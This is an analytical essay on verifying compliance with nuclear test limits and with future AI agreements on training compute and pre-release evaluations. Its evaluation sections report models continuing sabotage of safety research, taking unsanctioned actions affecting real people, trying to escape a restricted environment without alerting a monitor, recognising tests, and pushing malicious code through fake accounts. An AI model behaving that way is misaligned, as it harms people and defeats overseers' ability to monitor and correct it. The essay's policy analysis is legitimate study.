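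Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. A Defense Department witness told senators in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have a yield as high as 300 "with 95 percent probability". The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than 1 chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below, and that the chance of two such explosions both doing so was about 1 in 1,600. The second figure assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. An excessive geological correction would have made both estimates too low, so it was important to get the correction right as well as to collect more data.

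The director of the arms control agency made a different mistake in 1988. He told Congress that a violation was likely, on the grounds that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning fails because it implies that any state is probably cheating if its rivals have poor instruments.

### Slight, unintended breaches

Weapon designers cannot predict the yield of an experimental device exactly, and a test planned for 150 kilotons might produce somewhat more. The two governments discussed this in the autumn of 1974 and the spring of 1976, according to a treaty history published by the Federation of American Scientists. They agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, an understanding that people in the field called the "whoops" clause. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either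 side could ask for consultations.

The clause covered a tester's error in predicting a yield. It did not cover an observer's error in measuring one, which was usually much larger, and it did not define "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment compared the situation to police enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, who do not fine a driver clocked by radar at 58.7. The office suggested that, by that standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation had likely occurred.

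Even this tolerance was rather strict for the instruments of the day. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, more than a quarter of lawful tests at exactly 150 kilotons would produce estimates above 185. The share falls to about 15 per cent with a factor of 1.5, and to 5 or 6 per cent with a factor of 1.3. The fairness of a tolerance therefore depends on the accuracy of the measurement.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

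Seismologists could reduce the uncertainty in two ways. They could combine several kinds of wave, because the random errors in each were largely independent. If n methods each have an uncertainty factor F, the combined factor is:

F^(1/√n)

Three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, would together have an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. Combining methods doesn't reduce an error they all share, so analysts also needed to calibrate the Soviet site by recording explosions there whose yields they knew from another source.

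The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder on the surface times the shortening. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gives the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismology to do equally well once the site was calibrated, without requiring foreign technicians at every test.

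In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed trying both methods at both countries' test sites, and the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment. Each would explode one device of 100 to 150 kilotons while the other's scientists measured the yield. The tests took place in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in September.

CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had put it at 140, the planned yield. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit, which was reasonable, since 163 is only 16 per cent more than 140 and well within CORRTEX's stated error. But scientists had been asking the administration to make the same allowance for measurement error in Soviet tests.

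The experiment let each side check the seismic formula it used for the other's territory, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with leading to ratification. The 1990 protocol allowed each side to measure yield on site, and to record seismic waves at stations in the other's territory, for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Each side could also inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. Both thresholds were far below the 150-kiloton limit, so neither side had to allege a violation to take a measurement.

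In its February 1990 report, the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" but did not fully retract the charge. It wrote that past evidence "suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, before the treaty entered into force on 11 December, so the Americans never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

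### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, so there is no need to estimate whether a yield exceeded a limit. But at very low yields, instruments may record a signal too faint to identify. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of having conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

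The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, responded the same day. It said that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. It added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, whereas the reports concerned yields in the hundreds of tonnes.

The United States then published more evidence. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that it included a tiny seismic event recorded at a remote station in Kazakhstan, which American officials put at magnitude 2.75. In a second statement, on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence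 from these data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a wave pattern that might indicate an explosion but that natural earthquakes can also produce, and it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study, which estimated that decoupling in rock reduces apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-tonne explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. This makes the allegation possible, but it also makes it hard to tell from a faint signal whether the event was a large muffled explosion, a small one or an earthquake.

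China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Its ambassador in Vienna relied on the CTBTO's first statement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That statement undercuts any claim that the network had detected a nuclear test, but it does not establish that no test took place. Outsiders could tell these two claims apart because the CTBTO had published its detection limit. An AI monitoring body should likewise publish the size of the smallest hidden training run it would expect to detect.

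The treaty provides for further investigation, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. Without that option, the two governments have been holding quiet talks on China's nuclear arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance, according to a September Wall Street Journal report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). At the end of that month, the United States set off a conventional explosion underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled test.

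By October the Trump administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, had already suggested consultations and confidence-building measures at former test sites to clarify such allegations. A visit now might not settle what happened in 2020, but it could help each side interpret future faint signals.

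### Estimating a training run

Suppose that a future agreement prohibits training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that one party suspects another of exceeding this. Its analysts believe that a data centre trained a single model on 30,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at most, and they assume a utilisation of 40 per cent, meaning that the run achieved 40 per cent of that peak. All these inputs are illustrative. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

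30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

If utilisation was 40 per cent, the run's estimated total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is 4 per cent over the limit of 10^26. At 30 per cent utilisation the total falls to 0.78 × 10^26, and at 50 per cent it rises to 1.30 × 10^26. The run crosses the limit at about 38.6 per cent. Utilisation depends on software and on the network between the chips, which are hard to judge from outside the building.

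The chip count and the dates would be uncertain too. If the analysts' figures are accurate to within a factor of 1.25 for utilisation, 1.2 for chips and 1.1 for duration, and the errors are independent, the combined factor is about 1.36. That is close to the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, and it still leaves a range from 0.77 to 1.41 × 10^26.

The assumed utilisation affects the estimates in much the same way as the geological correction did. If analysts assume 40 per cent for every run in a country whose engineers typically achieve 30, they will overestimate all of the runs by a third, and studying more runs will not reduce the error. The error can also favour a cheat. A developer that achieves 50 per cent, and knows that its rivals assume 35, could complete the run of 1.30 × 10^26 while they estimated it at 0.91 × 10^26.

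The parties could calibrate their estimates with a counterpart to the Joint Verification Experiment. Each would carry out an agreed training job of known size at one of its own data centres while the other side measured power use and whatever else it normally observed. They would need to repeat the exercise with each new generation of chips and training software, which change much faster than the rock at a nuclear test site.

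### What an alarm means

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of training runs break the limit. A detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the runs that do and, mistakenly, for 5 per cent of those that do not. These figures too are illustrative. Among 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
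| Run above the limit | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful run | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, come from actual violations. An official who hears that the detector is "90 per cent accurate" may well assume that the accused is 90 per cent likely to be guilty.

If a second detector with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability of a violation would rise to about 87 per cent. This holds only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Two intelligence agencies that assume the same utilisation, for example, will tend to be wrong about the same runs.

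The answer also depends on how likely a violation seemed beforehand, so two officials can reason correctly from a single alarm and reach different conclusions. One who had put the probability of a violation at 1 per cent should raise it to about 15 per cent, while one who had put it at 30 per cent should raise it to about 89 per cent. The historical record offers some guidance on what starting probability to use. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found only a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, and the systems detected all of them. Undetected violations would be missing from that count, though, and states may be more tempted to violate an AI agreement.

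### Where to set the thresholds

Since most first alarms may be false, an agreement should make it easier to ask a question than to find a breach. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and an uncertainty factor of 1.3, the parties might agree on bands like these:

| Outside estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 × 10^26 | None beyond the usual declarations |
| 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^26 | Another party may ask for an explanation, supported by records |
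| Above 1.3 × 10^26 | The parties presume a breach unless the records show otherwise |

A run exactly at the limit would produce an estimate above 1.3 × 10^26 only about 2 per cent of the time, so few lawful developers would face a presumption of guilt. The drawback is that a developer whose run used 1.3 × 10^26 would avoid the presumption half the time, although the run would almost certainly prompt a request for records.

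Developers may also treat the upper edge of a tolerance band as the real limit. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 would face only about a 10 per cent chance of an estimate above 1.3 × 10^26. To discourage this, the band should apply only to outside estimates. If the developer's own records show 1.1 × 10^26, the run was over the limit. The parties should also set the limit somewhat below the scale that worries them, so that a small excess does little harm.

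There is less reason to copy the allowance for unintended breaches. Weapon designers learned a test's yield only after the explosion, while a developer can count operations during a run and program it to stop at the limit. Faulty software might still let a run exceed the limit, so a narrow allowance may be worthwhile if it defines a "slight" breach as a percentage over the limit and requires prompt notice.

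The bands will work only if the parties agree beforehand on an error model for calculating the estimate. The model would specify the default utilisation, the evidence that can change it, the treatment of shared errors and the confidence level. The Office of Technology Assessment showed that a factor of two at 95 per cent confidence describes nearly the same uncertainty as a factor of 1.3 at 50 per cent. A government could therefore make one monitoring system look much better than another merely by changing the confidence level.

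### How much certainty is enough

Negotiators in the 1970s and 1980s aimed to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the violator's gains, rather than to catch every violation, as Podvig and Woolf explain. Paul Nitze defended the INF Treaty to senators in 1988 on roughly these terms, claiming high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not hide a militarily meaningful force for long. The Nixon and Ford administrations had similarly reasoned that a single nuclear test somewhat over 150 kilotons might escape notice but would gain the Soviet Union little, and that a sustained series would be detected.

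This reasoning does not apply well to AI. A weapons programme usually needs many tests, and each one increases the risk of exposure. One prohibited training run might produce the model the agreement was meant to prevent, and its owner could then copy it. The parties would therefore have to decide how large a single hidden run they could tolerate, and how soon they would need to detect it.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that technical evidence sets bounds on what states can detect, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI and illustrates it with the 1963 test-ban talks, where Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number was based on seismology. Opponents of an agreement can exploit this political discretion by treating every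 conceivable method of evasion as proof that the agreement cannot be verified.

The history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty supports much of Gallagher's argument. American officials considered a factor-of-two uncertainty adequate in 1974, but in the 1980s they insisted on a factor of 1.3, the figure claimed for CORRTEX. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as an advantage, because it was useless for verifying a complete test ban and time spent on it would delay one.

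Still, a government can have honest reasons to raise its standard. The Defense Department argued that Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons would be more useful than before. One can doubt that argument, but circumstances do change, and they would change faster under an AI agreement because algorithms keep improving.

Daley proposes that the parties test monitoring methods against evasion scenarios agreed in advance, with independent replication and stated confidence intervals. A government could still demand more certainty later, but it would have to point to a new test result or a new danger. Daley acknowledges that such tests would not remove politics from verification and would be of little use if either side distrusted the panel that ran them.

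## Judging whether an evaluation commitment was kept

Deciding whether an evaluation commitment was kept requires several judgements about how a developer tested its model and what it did with the results, whereas a dispute over the size of a training run concerns one number. Even if the developer got most of these points right, its government can still be accused of a violation over the remaining one.

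Suppose an agreement contains this clause: "Before releasing an advanced model, a developer shall test whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. If it can, the developer shall withhold the model until adequate safeguards are in place. Its government shall report the results within 30 days of release." A rival could dispute at least six parts of this clause, even though it looks clear.

| Part | What a rival could dispute |
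|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the developer tested the model it released or an earlier one |
| Tests | Whether the tests measured the ability that worried the parties |
| Elicitation | Whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do |
| Trigger | Whether the result was high enough to require action |
| Safeguards | Whether the precautions were adequate |
| Timing | When "release" happened, and so when the results were due |

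Developers save many versions of a model during training and keep changing it until release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *cyber lack of security and ai governance*, that version's abilities differed substantially from those of the final one. An honest test report can therefore describe a version that the developer never releases. Testing only the final version, however, may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. The clause above would not cover a model at that stage.

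The choice of test can reverse the finding. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests in which four Anthropic models acted as research agents inside imaginary AI companies. When the models did a whole task by themselves, none of them sabotaged it. In a second test, each model was given the record of a task in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Under a promise to withhold any model that "sabotages safety research", Mythos Preview would pass the first test and might fail the second. AISI considers the second test less direct evidence because the situation may not occur in real use, but a suspicious government would probably cite it anyway.

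### Disputes over company promises

AI companies have publicly made commitments of this kind since 2023, and critics have accused them of breaking several. Less is at stake than in a dispute between states, but the arguments concern the same parts of the commitment.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on every significant new model it released to the public, and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 it had promised transparency about how it assessed risks. Critics said it had broken these promises. Google replied that the release was experimental and that the report would follow when the model became generally available, although members of the public were already using it. Nobody had the authority to decide what counted as a release. A short report appeared in April and a much fuller one in June. In August,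 60 British parliamentarians still accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google maintained that it was meeting them.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having high cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that the model had this ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied. The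 state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 made a company's promise legally binding without making it any clearer. The company that wrote the ambiguous sentence was also the first to interpret it, and did so after releasing the model. An international agreement that let each party write its own testing framework would have the same problem, which would be worse if no court or attorney general could enforce the agreement.

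The third dispute is about whether a trigger had been reached. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's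 early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that after METR published its findings in November, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own.

Better measurement would probably not have prevented this disagreement. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Benchmark growth is not quite what the August statement described, but both ranges include two. When the uncertainty is this wide, a trigger has to specify whether it applies when the central estimate passes the threshold or as soon as the threshold has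 plausibly been passed. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a warning issued only once the evidence is certain may come too late to be useful.

### Why a second test may not settle the matter

If one government says that a model passed its tests and another doubts it, the obvious remedy is to test the model again. But a model can respond differently each time, so an honest second test may miss what the first one found. In cybersecurity exercises that AISI reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models. If every run carried the same independent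 risk, the chance of seeing no such action in five further runs would be:

(34/43)^5 ≈ 0.31

Even ten further runs would show nothing about 10 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team with a better harness may therefore get a higher score from an identical model. A team testing a year later will almost certainly have a better one, and the developer can fairly object that nobody could have obtained that score at the time of the first test.

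Teams can also count the same runs differently. In December 2026, AISI published AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release. In one simulation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, tried to leave a restricted computing environment while an automated monitor checked its actions but not its written reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. This figure leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 per cent of the total. If the refusals count, the success rate is:

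0.45 × 0.36 ≈ 0.16

One calculation gives a figure above a 25 per cent trigger, and the other gives a figure below it. The lower figure better describes how the tested model behaved, but the higher one may be a better guide to what could happen if someone trained the model not to refuse.

A harder problem is that models may recognise tests. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. This is one test of one model, and a model that considers the possibility may not conclude that it is being tested, or act differently if it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more relevant measurement. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced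 a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer than it is.

A model's ability to recognize tests weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that does something dangerous in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have noticed the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but after the Mythos 5 incident they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Repeating the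 same test would not tell these explanations apart, so testers would need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can get some of that evidence if they work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR what it called employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one.

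METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, shows how much that power matters. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers which redactions mattered to its conclusions, but readers had to take the conclusions largely on trust. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Even with the access it had, METR's own team was not unanimous about the speed-up, Brinsa notes.

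OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements differ in scope. Goodfire's findings, for example, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms on publication, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that group's terms in full. The main differences in control are these:

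| Assessor and company | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic decides what falls within predefined categories | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Limited to an agreed scope | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo publishes two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
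| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These agreements led to a dispute over access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, noted that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and it expected to deepen the arrangements. Transluce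 itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. On this evidence, the critics are right about Altman's promise. But OpenAI had also pledged to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of company promises, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly kept that vaguer commitment.

States could borrow much from these arrangements, but they should change who settles disagreements. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an agreement between states worked this way, the accused state would judge its own redactions. Transluce will, however, give that committee its unredacted findings. A treaty could adapt this by having assessors show the full report to a small panel with members from both sides, all bound to secrecy. The panel could then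 certify publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Assessors from a rival state would also need managed access, meaning inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

### What states could agree in advance

The parties would first have to decide whether to judge process or outcome. If they judge process, a developer complies when it runs the agreed tests with the agreed effort, reports them honestly and acts on the results. This is fair to developers, who know what they must do, but a careless or cynical one can complete every step and learn little about its model. Judging by outcome means asking whether the released model was dangerous. That is closer to what the parties care about, but it exposes an honest developer to blame whenever somebody later finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

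The two standards can have different consequences. Failing to test a model properly would be a breach. If a properly tested model still proved dangerous, the developer would have to restrict it or add safeguards, but would not be in breach. A government could then acknowledge that a model is dangerous without admitting a breach, which should make it less inclined to contest every result.

Neither standard is much use if the evidence has disappeared. Developers could preserve an exact copy of each model they test, along with its harness, settings, prompts and complete test logs. When testing begins, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and deposit it with both governments. The governments could learn nothing about the model from the fingerprint, but an inspector could use it years later to confirm that a stored copy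 is the original. Inspectors would still have to check that the developer released the same version. Since a preserved model is worth stealing, the copy should stay at the developer's site under seals from both sides.

With a preserved copy, the parties could retest the model jointly. The Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, is a useful precedent because both sides tried out their methods together. AI testers could likewise practise on a harmless model before any accusation arose. The protocol should fix in advance the number of runs, the tools, the time allowed for each task, and how to count refusals and faulty runs. Each team could contribute half of the tasks and keep them sealed until the test, so that the developer could not train the model on them. The teams should test once with the tools available at the time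 of the original evaluation, to help judge whether the developer complied, and once with current tools, to help judge whether the model is dangerous now.

The protocol could also define "adequate" safeguards by a test. For instance, each team might get 200 hours to try to get past them, with agreed rules for what counts as success. This would not prove that the safeguards would withstand everyone, but it would let the parties judge adequacy by the test result instead of disputing what the word means.

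Finally, each state could appoint its own technical team, and the two teams could publish separate conclusions. The analyses of the Mythos 5 incident are a small precedent. AISI (2026) published its investigation on the same day as Anthropic's, so readers could see where the two disagreed. A joint report that required consensus might have left the disagreement out. But each team will be under pressure to support its own government. To make that harder, each could write down, before the retest begins, how it would interpret the possible results.

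### Two teams on opposite sides of a trigger

In this invented example, an agreement requires safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 per cent of 200 specified tasks. A developer in State A tests its model, which solves 88 tasks (44 per cent), and releases it without safeguards. State B's team tests the same model and finds that it solves 116 tasks (58 per cent), so State B alleges a breach.

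The teams first ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the result on each task is independent, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5 points. A 14-point gap is 2.8 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons.

They then compare their logs and find that State B's team used a better harness. Under the protocol, they exchange methods. State A's team scores 57 per cent with State B's harness, and State B's team scores 45 per cent with State A's. The harness evidently explains nearly all of the difference, and neither team has falsified its results.

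The logs also show that the model had found the answer online in 9 of State B's 116 successes. Both teams agree to remove these, which leaves 107 successes, or 53.5 per cent. This is still above the trigger, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the teams cannot be sure that the model would solve half of all tasks of this type. Running the same 200 tasks again would do little to reduce the margin. To halve it, they would need about 800 different tasks, which might take months to write.

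If the trigger refers to the score on the agreed tasks, the model has crossed it and the developer must add safeguards. The model has not crossed it if the trigger requires 95 per cent confidence about tasks of this type in general. The agreement should have specified which trigger applies. For a dangerous ability, the score on the agreed tasks is the safer trigger, because delay benefits whoever has released the model.

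Whether State A committed a breach is a separate question that depends on what the agreement required. If it required only a basic harness, State A's developer followed the rules, though it now has to add safeguards to the model. If it required "the best tools reasonably available", the logs become relevant again, because they might show that the developer's engineers were already using a better harness for commercial work in the month of the test. State B's team would call that harness reasonably available, but State A's team might answer that it was an unfinished prototype, unsuitable for a formal evaluation. The two teams can publish agreed scores and an agreed explanation for the gap, along with their opposing interpretations of the phrase. More testing cannot settle which interpretation is right, so the governments would have to discuss it.

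## Raising a concern in a consultative body

A government that cannot settle a suspicion from its own evidence has to raise it with the other government. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Standing Consultative Commission. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty (reprinted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979), the commission was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". This wording let a government ask about something odd without first alleging a breach. But the article made providing information voluntary, so the other side had no duty to answer.

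The U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) gave each side a commissioner and a deputy. They were to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and as soon as possible after either commissioner asked for a session. The regulations, nine short paragraphs signed in May 1973, let a commissioner raise any matter within the commission's remit, with notice if possible, and write to the other commissioner between sessions. Each could bring whatever experts he thought necessary. The proceedings were private unless both agreed to publish them. The regulations had no voting rule and no deadline for replies, and with one commissioner on each side, the commission could settle a matter only if both governments were willing.

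Each side combined technical, military and diplomatic experience. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, had analysed foreign missiles at the CIA for 14 years, and his deputy was a general. The Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, was also a general, and his deputy, Viktor Karpov, later became an ambassador. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the two sides spent most of their first three sessions working out how to dismantle surplus weapons. They first discussed compliance complaints in early 1975, in a special session that the United States had requested. By then the two teams had worked together for nearly two years, which probably made the complaints easier to discuss.

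### From a finding to an answer

In 1973 American intelligence found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet missile sites. The SALT I Interim Agreement prohibited new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. If the silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking the agreement's central rule.

The State Department's compliance report of July 1979 describes how such a finding reached Geneva. Intelligence analysts first compared it with the text of the agreement. A committee from the interested agencies then reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do, and the president decided whether to raise the matter. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as commissioner in 1977, told senators that there were few fixed criteria. A question had to relate to a term of an agreement, and it should not expose intelligence sources, be trivial,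 or use more intelligence resources than the answer was worth. Beyond that, he thought the decision had to be made case by case.

The president also approved the commissioner's instructions, and a senior intelligence officer joined the delegation to protect sources. In Geneva the officials held formal plenary meetings and smaller meetings, usually among the commissioners, their deputies and their executive secretaries. For the most sensitive questions, the Soviet commissioner often preferred a nearly private conversation, though the two commissioners still exchanged formal statements. Graybeal could tell from the replies that the questions were reaching the top of the Soviet government.

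The Soviet side answered that the silos were hardened posts from which crews would control missile launches. This answer was not proof, but it gave American analysts a specific claim to check. Discussions continued through 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence collected more information, which supported the Soviet explanation. In early 1977 the United States closed the matter but kept watching the sites. The suspicion had been reasonable but wrong, and clearing it up had taken more than three years.

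### Radar tests and silo shelters

The second case concerned the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. The ABM Treaty barred each side from giving air-defence equipment the ability to stop long-range missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that an SA-5 radar had tracked missiles in flight. The Soviet Union might have been starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, or merely using the radar to measure its own missile tests.

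In April 1972 the United States had issued a statement interpreting "in an ABM mode". The statement exempted radars used for measurement or safety at a test range, and Graybeal conceded that it may have hurt the American case. Soviet officials denied having tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and added that the treaty did not limit radars used for measurement or safety. The radar activity stopped soon after the United States raised the matter. The United States never established whether the Soviet Union stopped because of the complaint or because it had the data it wanted, but it saw none of the changes to the rest of the SA-5 system that a real missile defence would have required.

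In the third case, the Soviet Union accused the United States of deliberately concealing Minuteman missile silos, which the Interim Agreement prohibited if it impeded verification. American crews had long put shelters over the silos during construction to keep out the weather. These covered 300 or 700 square feet until 1973, when the crews began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet while they modernised and hardened the silos. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States replied that the weather was the only reason for the shelters.

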